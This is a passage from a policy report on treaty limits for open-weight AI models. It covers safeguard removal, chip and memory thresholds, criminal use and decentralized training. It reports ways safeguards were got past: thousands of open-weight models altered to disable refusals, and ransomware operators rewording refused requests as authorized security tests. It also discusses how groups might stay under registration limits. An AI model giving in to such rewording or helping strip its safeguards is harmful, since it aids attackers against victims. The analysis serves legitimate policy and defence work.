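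States could go further and make it a crime to remove safeguards, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to ban private production of chemical weapons. Such a law might deter companies from selling modified models openly, but it would be hard to enforce against a person working on a private computer. Limits on training compute would not help, because retraining uses too little of it. The retraining that O'Brien's filtered models withstood took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Retraining a model with 22 billion active parameters on the same amount of text would take about 4 × 10¹⁹, or 1/250 of what the Scher draft lets anyone use without reporting it.

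The obligations therefore have to apply before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already asks open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on documentation, because they can't easily monitor use later. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that EU rules partially exempt openly released models, even though the decision to release determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards.

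Data filtering suits a treaty better than refusal training, because it takes place while inspectors can still examine the developer's work. The Scher draft would already require developers to disclose their training data for runs that need approval. Outsiders know little about what companies filter or how well the filtering works. The UK AI Security Institute rates audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as two of the most important measures.

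Either measure would need to cover every capable publisher. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is good enough for the purpose, so one unfiltered release can cancel the benefit of many filtered ones. Unfiltered models that are already public have the same effect, up to their own level of ability. New filtering rules could therefore only deny attackers abilities that those models lack and that users cannot add.

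A developer can also offer more than a closed service without publishing the full model. It might release the model to progressively larger groups, keep some of its layers on company servers, or tie it to approved hardware. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps on the way to full release. All have practical problems. For instance, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and secure hardware is expensive. But the developer keeps some control and can still decide against full release, and a treaty could require it to hold back if the limited release went badly.

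### Casual misuse

Defenders of default safeguards can reply that most people never remove them. Bengio and colleagues agree that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. The UK AI Security Institute considers detachable filters useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and other companies can build them into their products. Someone who impulsively asks for help with a crime may give up after a refusal.

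Default safeguards can deter casual misuse, which is a good reason to keep fitting them, but this protection is limited because only one person needs the skill to remove them. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been modified to disable safeguards. A casual user can download one of these instead of altering the original. Hosting sites struggle to find and remove such models among so many others. How well safeguards deter casual misuse therefore depends partly on hosting companies, which did not train the model and which a treaty aimed at developers might not cover.

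Deterring casual users also does less to support a treaty against mass-casualty weapons than to prevent ordinary crime. It could reduce fraud and harassment by discouraging impulsive requests, but a group prepared to spend months on an attack is unlikely to give up because the first copy of a model it tries refuses to help.

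## What a private group needs to use a published model

A private group that wants to run a published model needs chips with enough memory to hold it and someone able to set it up. A small company could afford the hardware for all but the largest models, and a group that cannot buy chips can rent them. Once the model is running, hacking takes little more than skill and access to a target's network. Making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory work, which a downloaded model does not provide.

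### Memory

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The memory needed, in bytes, is roughly

*M* = *N* × *b* / 8,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bits that store each one, and dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers often work at 16 bits and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding saves memory but usually costs some accuracy.

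Scher and colleagues exempt small groups of chips from registration, with the limit set at sixteen H100s. This limits memory as well as computing power, because sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes (GB). Z.ai's page, *GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, while its download listing, *GLM-5.2*, lists 753 billion. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take about 750 GB, so they fit on sixteen H100s. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Those weights take about 1,400 GB, which requires eighteen H100s and exceeds the limit.

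The larger model is not necessarily the more dangerous one. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet in August 2026 it matched Kimi K3 on a general index. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. A group could therefore run one of the strongest open-weight hacking models on chips the draft leaves unregistered.

The formula gives a minimum, because developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* and the cloud company Spheron give somewhat larger sizes for most versions. A user's post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for GLM-5.2*, gives the highest figure for 8 bits.

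| Model | By the formula | Reported size | Fits in 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 at 16 bits | 1,506 GB | About 1,500 GB | No |
| GLM-5.2 at 8 bits | 753 GB | 800–893 GB | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 377 GB | About 465 GB | Yes |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | – | No |

A running model also needs working memory, mainly for a cache of the text it has already processed. The *GLM-5.2* guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, uses eight H200 chips by default. Together they hold 1,128 GB, below the registration limit. Pipeshift reports that the guide recommends eight of the newer B200s for the longest texts. By Spheron's figures, these hold 408 GB more than the H200s in total, so an owner would have to register them.

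Owners of Kimi K3 could also get under the limit by keeping many of its parameters in ordinary computer memory, which the draft's definition does not count. They could do this because the model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but it would run much more slowly. Rounding the weights to 3 bits would cut them to about 1,050 GB, with some further loss of quality.

### Gaming hardware

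In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, for example, a Qwen3 model from July 2025 with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on a general index, one point above OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. GPT-5, released a week after the Qwen3 model, scored 69. Epoch AI warned that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

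That finding concerned small models. The leading open-weight models were already too large for one gaming card in 2025, and they have grown since. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for the cache. GLM-5.2 has about twelve times as many parameters. In May, the blog Intelligibberish (2026) ranked the models that fit on one gaming card, and the largest had 35 billion parameters.

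One of them, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 77% on SWE-Bench Verified, the public test of software repairs. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model. The test settings may have differed, but the small model is unlikely to be better at programming. Its higher score looks more like a result of the tuning that Epoch AI warned about.

A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, predicted that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called the prediction conservative. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. If the prediction is right, models that run on a gaming card will then be about two years behind the closed frontier, at least twice the lag that Epoch AI found.

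Smaller models are improving quickly, though. The cloud company Vultr describes GLM 5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, as better than GLM-5.2. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes 160 GB, five times what the gaming card holds. Epoch AI's finding may still be true of exam-style questions. For long tasks such as breaking into a network, models that fit on a gaming card are probably more than a year behind, although the evidence is limited.

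### One copy and thousands of agents

Someone who can run one copy of a model may not be able to run a large team of AI agents, because agents working at the same time each need their own share of the cache. When Vultr ran GLM-5 on eight B200s, the cache had room for about 690,000 tokens. If each agent keeps 100,000 tokens of notes, code and results, that machine can serve about seven at once. A thousand agents would need about 145 such machines, or 1,160 chips. At Spheron's price of $42 an hour for eight B200s, renting the machines would cost about $146,000 a day.

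This is a rough upper estimate, because agents spend much of their time waiting for other programs to finish and can take turns if speed doesn't matter. Newer models also tend to need less cache per token. But the difference in scale still leaves a treaty some influence. Limits on unregistered chips can make it harder to run a thousand copies in secret, even though they cannot keep a published model away from a small group.

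A group could try to avoid a limit on cluster size by spreading copies of a model over many small clusters and arguing that each cluster is below the limit. Copies that work on separate targets can be split up this way because they don't need to exchange data.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Turning browser security fixes into attacks cost roughly $1,000 per release with GLM-5.3. If that trend applied, the same work would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

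### Skill, money, time and secrecy

Zhang describes potential attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

Running a model on one's own hardware requires the second of five levels of technical skill, and altering its weights requires the fourth. Someone who downloads a version from which others have already removed the safeguards needs only the second level.

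Small budgets can rent a lot of computing power. Zhang cites a RAND description of a lone professional attacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000. At Spheron's price, $10,000 would rent a machine with eight B200s for ten days. In its safety policy, the AI company Magic considers a talented undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million for computing. That would rent about eleven of these machines for all three months.

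A private group can also wait for better models. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two closed OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network on their own, although the testers had planted no route for an attack. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, a comparable open-weight model would appear around the middle of 2027.

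Secrecy matters a great deal for enforcement, though Zhang's scheme does not treat it as a separate attribute. A company that runs a closed model can read its customers' requests. A company that rents out chips usually sees less, but it has payment records and can cut off service. Someone with a private machine leaves only the record of buying it. Sixteen H100s, at about $500,000 in total, are a conspicuous purchase for an individual, but gaming cards are not.

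The table compares five kinds of non-state actor. The entries are generalizations, and particular groups will differ.

| Actor | Usual strengths | Usual shortages | What states can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Money, chips, specialists | Secrecy | Licenses, premises, bank accounts |
| Organized criminals | Hacking skill, income, division of labor | Laboratory skill | Payments, rented servers, arrests |
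| Terrorist groups | Persistence, willingness to kill | Technical staff, laboratories | Materials, travel, informants |
| Volunteers | Programming skill, many computers | Large budgets, central control | Websites that share models |
| Individuals | Secrecy | Money, helpers, equipment | Purchases, tips, online accounts |

Companies have the most resources and are the easiest to restrain. Volunteers rarely intend harm, but the models they modify and share can reach people who do. Terrorist groups vary too much to be given a single ranking. Zhang notes that a small extremist cell may have little money or equipment but considerable expertise and time.

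Zhang bases the levels of organization partly on a study of 254 cases of terrorism from 1970 to 2007. Larger groups can divide the work, recover from failures and carry out several projects at once. Other research links a group's size and connections to how many people it kills. AI agents may weaken this link by letting one person delegate work that used to need a team. Lawfare reports that one hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The link probably still holds where people must do physical work.

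### Hacking and biology

A hacking agent can do most of its work on a computer and test the results immediately. If an attack fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes this pattern in a ransomware attack on British schools in September 2026. Each of nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, regardless of how much the attacker had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

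Biological work does not allow such a loop. A model can suggest an experiment, but someone must obtain the materials, carry out the procedure and wait for cells to grow. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Zhang cites research on past weapons programs that treats a lack of this knowledge as a binding constraint, even for people with advanced scientific training.

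AI has made some of this expertise easier to obtain. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had only internet search. The novices with access to the models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. In OpenAI's tests before the release of gpt-oss, the best models, some of them open-weight, came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

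Answering such questions is easier than doing the work, so these results do not show that a novice could make a weapon, though they don't rule it out either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

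Some people take comfort from the laboratory bottleneck, but it limits the danger in only one respect. Suppose a group succeeds only if it makes a sound plan, with probability *k*, and then carries it out, with probability *l*. Its chance of success is

*P* = *k* × *l*.

If *l* is 1% and a model raises *k* from 20% to 80%, *P* rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Poor laboratory skills keep the chance below 1%, but the model still makes success four times as likely. These numbers are illustrative. A model that helped with troubleshooting would also raise *l*.

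Once a model is public, a treaty can do more to prevent its misuse in biology than in hacking, because states can still control dangerous samples, equipment and laboratories. Resolution 1540 already requires them to control the materials. A hacker needs none of these things, but usually needs a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw to get into a network, so the best way left for a state to prevent attacks is to improve the security of possible victims.

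### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence that criminals use open-weight models comes from The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang whose internal chats leaked in May 2026. In early 2026 it had the second most victims among ransomware groups that list their victims publicly, according to Check Point Research. KELA, an intelligence firm, reports that members discussed using Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi for coding and other technical tasks. A timeline by Ransom-ISAC, an organization that tracks ransomware, shows that in April they shared a Qwen model that had no safeguards and rented a GPU to analyze data.

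The chats do not suggest that the models carried out whole attacks. One member built a control panel in three days with AI but stressed that someone still had to understand and correct the output. The security company Sophos, in *GOLD SHERWOOD*, considers it unclear how the group used DeepSeek. Lawfare's general assessment is that open-weight models speed up the work of expert attackers, but that nobody can simply tell one to conduct a fully automated campaign.

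Many criminals prefer models that someone else hosts. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes partners of The Gentlemen and another gang who targeted an estimated 62 organizations. They sent requests to commercial models through OpenRouter, an online service, and a person approved each step. When a model refused, the operator usually reworded the request as an authorized security test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Xanthorox, a criminal tool advertised as self-hosted AI, relied on commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

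Convenience probably explains much of this preference. The preference helps enforcement, since a hosting company can close an account. But criminals who lose their accounts can move to downloaded models, so stricter rules for hosted services may increase the use of open-weight ones.

Successful attacks also often rely on ordinary weaknesses. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a criminal who scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed success. The attacks that succeeded used leaked passwords and a single unpatched program. Cimpanu's *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (2026) describes a much larger operation, in which the thieves used a wide range of AI tools but entered through a flaw that had been public for a year. A treaty that kept only the newest abilities out of reach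 would do little to prevent such crimes, because older models are good enough for them.

Nobody knows what share of attacks involves open-weight models. The figure in the headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. In the school attack, Baciu's team could not determine which model the attacker used or whether it ran locally.

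The available evidence also over-represents closed models. AI companies can find misuse in their own records, whereas investigators usually learn about a privately run model only when criminals leak their files or leave a server exposed. The small number of confirmed cases involving privately run models is therefore weak evidence that their misuse is rare. All of the cases above involve hacking or extortion, and none involves a biological attack.

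### Marginal risk

Defenders of open release argue that governments should judge a new model by its marginal risk, the measure OpenAI used for gpt-oss. If *R*(*A*) is the risk when attackers have the set of tools *A*, the marginal risk of a model *m* is

Δ*R* = *R*(*A* with *m*) − *R*(*A*).

A government that judged models by their total ability to help with harm could ban some that add almost nothing to what people can already do. Much dangerous information is already online, earlier open-weight models remain available, and determined users can often get around the safeguards of closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways to defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

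Critics object that the answer depends on what goes into *A*. Suppose a new model answers 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. If attackers would otherwise score 15% using a search engine, the model adds 45 points. If they already have an open-weight model that scores 50%, it adds only 10. If they can trick a closed model that scores 65% into answering, it appears to add nothing. Zhang argues that developers who make different assumptions about the attacker are in effect measuring from different baselines. A model that would greatly help a novice might add little for an expert.

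The usual comparisons of test scores also leave out refusals. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. An attacker who can't get around those refusals gains far more from the open-weight model than one would expect from its score. The marginal risk of an open-weight model may also grow after release, as developers of closed models fix weaknesses in their own.

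Defensive uses also complicate the calculation. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An estimate of Δ*R* will be too high if it ignores defensive uses, and too low if it assumes every defender will promptly use the new model.

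Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for one company deciding on one release, provided the company states which attackers and alternatives it is considering. It is less suitable as a treaty rule, because small permitted increases add up and a treaty would change the alternatives. If states made closed models much harder to misuse, attackers would have fewer substitutes for open-weight models, and a release that adds little risk today could add a good deal.

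## Training models with volunteers' computers over the internet

If governments stopped companies from publishing strong models, volunteers could try to train a replacement by pooling their own computers over ordinary internet connections, which is called decentralized training. Covenant-72B, the largest such run when its developers announced it in March 2026, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth as many as Grok 4. But the Scher draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Covenant-72B reached almost half that limit.

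Large AI companies also train single models across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training. They call training "decentralized" only when a community supplies the computers and no central organization coordinates them. By that definition, no run was fully decentralized when they wrote in July 2025. The distinction matters because a government can stop a company's run with one order, even if the run spans several data centers.

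### Why training needs fast connections

When training is spread over many machines, each machine usually holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. After every batch, each machine calculates how the weights should change. The machines average these changes, called gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. Each exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

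Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take on a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 million bits a second. If *N* is the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits per gradient value and *B* the speed of the connection, one exchange takes about

*t* = 2*Nb* / *B*.

The factor of two accounts for each machine both sending and receiving the values. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits per value, *t* is about eight days. Training that model took about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, a model could have only about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

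### Separate copies and occasional averaging

A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets the copies exchange information much less often. A run repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and receives different training data.
2. Each copy trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each participant subtracts the new weights from the old ones and compresses the difference.
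4. The participants exchange the compressed differences and average them.
5. Everyone applies the average to the copy they started from, which gives them all the same new model.

The copies diverge while they train separately, so the result can be worse than with ordinary training. In the DiLoCo tests, the copies could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging 500 times less often would cut the 5,000 years for DeepSeek-V3 to about ten. Sending each value with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to a little over one year.

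Participants can also send only the largest changes. In Covenant-72B, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues report in *Covenant-72B* (2026), each participant sent 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending everything at 32 bits, this made the message smaller by a factor of

(4,096 / 64) × (32 / 14) ≈ 146.

The participants saved whatever they left out of a message and added it to later ones, so less information was lost. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed about 70 seconds to exchange results, so their chips were training about 94% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a smaller run that the start-up Prime Intellect reported in December 2024, was about 82%.

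Epoch AI expects such methods to allow much larger runs, although developers have not tried many of them at scale or in combination. A harder problem is that quality falls as the number of copies rises. Going from one copy to eight costs as much performance as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, a run with *n* copies needs

*k* = 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

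times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. For 10,000 copies, *k* is about 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it with anything like that many copies. If it is roughly right, a run of 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 copies would produce a model that a single data center could match with about 1.7 × 10²³. A treaty limit that simply counts operations would then be stricter, in terms of ability, for volunteers than for companies.

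### Splitting one model across many machines

With DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory to train the whole model, so home computers can't train large models this way. The alternative is to split the series of layers through which a language model processes text, so that each machine has to hold only some of them. One machine computes the first few layers and passes its results to another, which computes the next few. Corrections to the weights then travel back through the same machines in reverse order.

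Pluralis Research, an AI company, used this approach for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how the company divided the model into seven stages. A passage of 4,096 tokens produced 671 million bits of results at each boundary between stages. Sending them over a connection of 200 million bits a second would take more than three seconds, far longer than the computation. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that about a hundredth as many numbers could describe the same results exactly. This design left the model with fewer adjustable parameters than an ordinary model with the same layout, which would have roughly 12 billion.

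Splitting a model across computers becomes easier as models grow. The traffic between stages grows in proportion to the width of a layer, while the computation within each stage grows with the square of the width, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But very large models also need more stages, and each additional stage adds delay.

Macrocosmos reports in *Orion-100B* that an early run split a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters, into 16 stages on single chips around the world and reached about 65% of the speed of a data center. Speed in an early run is weak evidence about the quality of a finished model.

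Reinforcement learning, the final part of training, may be easier to do over the internet than the main part. Most machines only run the model and send back its attempts at a task, and they can use weights that are a few steps old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated the attempts did four times as much computing as those that adjusted the weights.

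The resulting model was less impressive than the engineering. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralized training was the cause. If the method comes to work well, volunteers could download a strong model and improve it instead of training one from scratch.

### What the runs have achieved

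The table applies the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND* to four runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The last two columns compare each run with the Scher draft's thresholds for approval and prohibition.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²² | Share of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 6 | 6% |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29 | 29% |
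| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48 | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 | 3% |

Pluralis measured a slightly higher total for its run, 3.1 × 10²². The draft would have required advance approval for all four and banned none outright.

The word "volunteers" only loosely describes the participants in some of these runs, since they supplied expensive hardware and some earned rewards. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 machines at once, each with eight H100s. Eight H100s would cost about $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues give. Covenant-72B required at least eight B200s from each participant, which cost about $30,000 a month to rent at Spheron's prices. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with about 17 in an average round. They earned rewards through Bittensor, a network that uses a blockchain (a shared public record)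 to coordinate and pay people who supply computing.

Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of volunteer computing. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, 330 outside machines took part, each with a single graphics card, usually a consumer model. They were still not typical home computers, since Pluralis required at least 80 GB of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, and half the machines had more than 500 GB of RAM.

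Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own data-center machines, which supplied about 30% of the pooled computing power, and kept four machines in each of the five stages between. If those were similar to its other machines, Pluralis supplied more than half of the total. The whole network was 63% as efficient as a group of H100s in one place, so about 25 H100s could have trained the model equally fast. The run is good evidence that the method works with ordinary graphics cards, but it involved little computing.

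The quality of the models has varied widely. Lidin and colleagues tested several of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on general knowledge with four options per question. Covenant-72B answered 67% correctly, INTELLECT-1 33%, and Consilience 24%, which is no better than guessing. Nous Research, the start-up that organized the Consilience run, says in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run proved training over the internet was possible and that the company would now concentrate on performance.

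Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in the usual way, scored 66% on the same test. By the approximation above, it took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so Covenant-72B matched its score with little more than half the compute. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose better training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. After both models were trained further for chat, Covenant-72B did better at competition mathematics and worse on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

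Pluralis compared its run with a centralized one and found that the two predicted text almost equally well, with the centralized run slightly ahead. But the centralized run used the same compression and stopped before the halfway point. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines and slow connections did little damage, but not how much damage the compression did.

A private developer with a rich donor can use far more computation than any of these networks. In September 2026 the nonprofit Open Athena began training a model on chips donated by the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is five times as many as Covenant-72B used and well above the threshold for the draft's ban. The run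 is also much easier to regulate than these networks, because the nonprofit and its donor are publicly known.

### How large these runs could become

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20 times a year. The largest training runs overall had recently grown about fivefold a year. If frontier runs are *G* times as large as decentralized ones, and both trends continue, decentralized runs would catch up after

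*T* = ln *G* / ln(20 / 5) years.

If decentralized training runs kept growing at their current pace relative to frontier runs, they would close a thousandfold gap in compute in five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, but it does not expect the fast growth to last long enough for decentralized runs to catch up this decade.

Some of that early growth was easy because the first projects were tiny. In one run, which *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) dates to 2021, volunteers with consumer hardware did in 22 days what would have taken eight data-center chips of the time about three months. More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1 and came 15 months later, a rate of about fivefold a year. At that rate, decentralized runs would grow only as fast as frontier runs and never catch up. Two runs cannot establish a trend, but they are a reason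 to doubt that growth of 20 times a year will continue.

Epoch AI estimates the upper limit on the size of decentralized training networks by looking at two other networks of separately owned machines. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached a peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that speed would total about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the training of GPT-4 and more than three times that of Kimi K2.5. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the size of Grok 4's. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their present scale.

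Neither Folding@home nor Bitcoin is a close comparison. Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different kind of work from protein simulation, so Folding@home's raw speed cannot be applied directly to training. Its volunteers also gave spare time on machines they already had, for a medical cause. Bitcoin miners bought equipment because they expected to profit from it, and a decentralized AI project would have to offer a similar return to attract as much money. There is small-scale demand to take part. Clients from 612 internet addresses tried to join the Pluralis run, and 404 of them never got in, mostly because it was full.

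Developers of decentralized training still seem to find central facilities attractive. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture capital in decentralized training by mid-2025 and noted that Prime Intellect hoped to produce a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. The company then trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Large AI companies can also adopt any useful technique that volunteers invent and apply it to far more chips.

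Others doubt that governments need to worry yet. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz point out that only about a dozen companies own enough hardware to train a frontier model, even if they spread it over many sites. Governments can monitor that few companies. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Their arguments about frontier models are persuasive, and decentralized training runs since then have not refuted them.

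A decentralized run would need about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B to match the training compute of Grok 4, but only a little more than twice as much to pass 10²⁴ operations. A treaty meant to halt frontier development could therefore tolerate decentralized runs for years, but one that relied on 10²⁴ operations as a safe ceiling for everyone would have to deal with them much sooner.

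### Who would be responsible

The Scher draft's registration rule covers chips that people pool over the internet. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by MIRI, the research institute behind the draft, found that spreading hardware over many small sites could still weaken the registration limit. The drafters responded by adding a memory limit of 1,280 GB, so a group of chips above either limit must be registered.

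The draft's procedure for approving and pausing runs also assumes that each one has an operator and a location. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralized run might have nobody to hold accountable and no means of shutting it down. The runs so far have not gone that far. In both of the 2026 runs, identifiable organizations did much of the essential work:

| Task | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
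|---|---|---|
| Designing the model and the training plan | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Deciding whose work counted | A validator on the Bittensor network | Pluralis's admission server |
| Supplying the computers | At least 70 participants | 330 outside machines and Pluralis |
| Keeping saved copies of the weights | The validator with the largest stake | Pluralis |

A government with authority over Pluralis could have ended its training run with a single order. The company approved every machine that joined and could expel one by refusing to renew its digital pass. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They have published the code, though, and aim to build a system that needs no central coordination.

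Responsibility for Covenant-72B was more widely shared. The validator, a participant with money at stake in the network, tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose up to 20 of them per round. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, the developers' account, the validator with the largest stake also kept the saved copies of the model that latecomers needed. Participants exchanged their results through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. Covenant AI's engineers changed the training plan during the run, when fewer people took part than expected, and did the final training themselves. A state could have approached the developers, the validator or the storage company, and any of them could at least have disrupted the run.

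Such a network may outlast the people who started it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company with a commercial interest in the subject because it sells blockchain services, reports that the team behind Covenant-72B left the network in April and that others carried on with plans for a much larger model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* confirms that the same part of Bittensor has since produced another model, with 10 billion parameters, through an open competition. An order against the founders might therefore not have closed the network.

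States could also hold participants responsible. A treaty on AI could follow Resolution 1540 and require laws against organizing, financing or knowingly joining a prohibited run. Prosecutors would have to prove that a participant knew what the run was, which should be possible when the project recruits in public, as these did. Pluralis, for instance, ran a website that showed the training's progress and the machines' locations. A severe penalty would be harder to justify for someone who lent one graphics card for a week.

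Acting against participants in one country may also fail to stop a run. Partway through the training of Pluralis-8B, many outside machines left at the same time. The model briefly got worse at predicting text, then recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. The run survived the loss partly because Pluralis's own machines stayed, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a government removed the organizer too.

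It is less clear which state would have failed in its duty. If participants lived in thirty countries, each government could say that only a small part of the run took place on its territory and that it had no power over the rest. A treaty could reduce this problem by making the state where the organizers live chiefly responsible, and by requiring every member to stop its residents from taking part once another member reported a prohibited run. Organizers in a country outside the treaty would still be out of reach, but members could cut off participants and companies on their territory.

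Covenant AI published its model's weights under a license that lets anyone use them, so identifying the participants afterwards would not let states withdraw the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes that people train and run a model together without anyone ever being able to assemble the full weights. Pluralis-8B did not achieve this, because Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of the weights from them. If a later system succeeded, no single person could hand over the model or delete it. But the model would run only while enough participants kept their machines connected, which would give states a way to stop it that they do not have with a model anyone can download.

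## How falling training costs weaken a compute limit

Even if decentralized runs stayed below the Scher draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, the models they produced could keep improving. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. If the capability takes *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it takes

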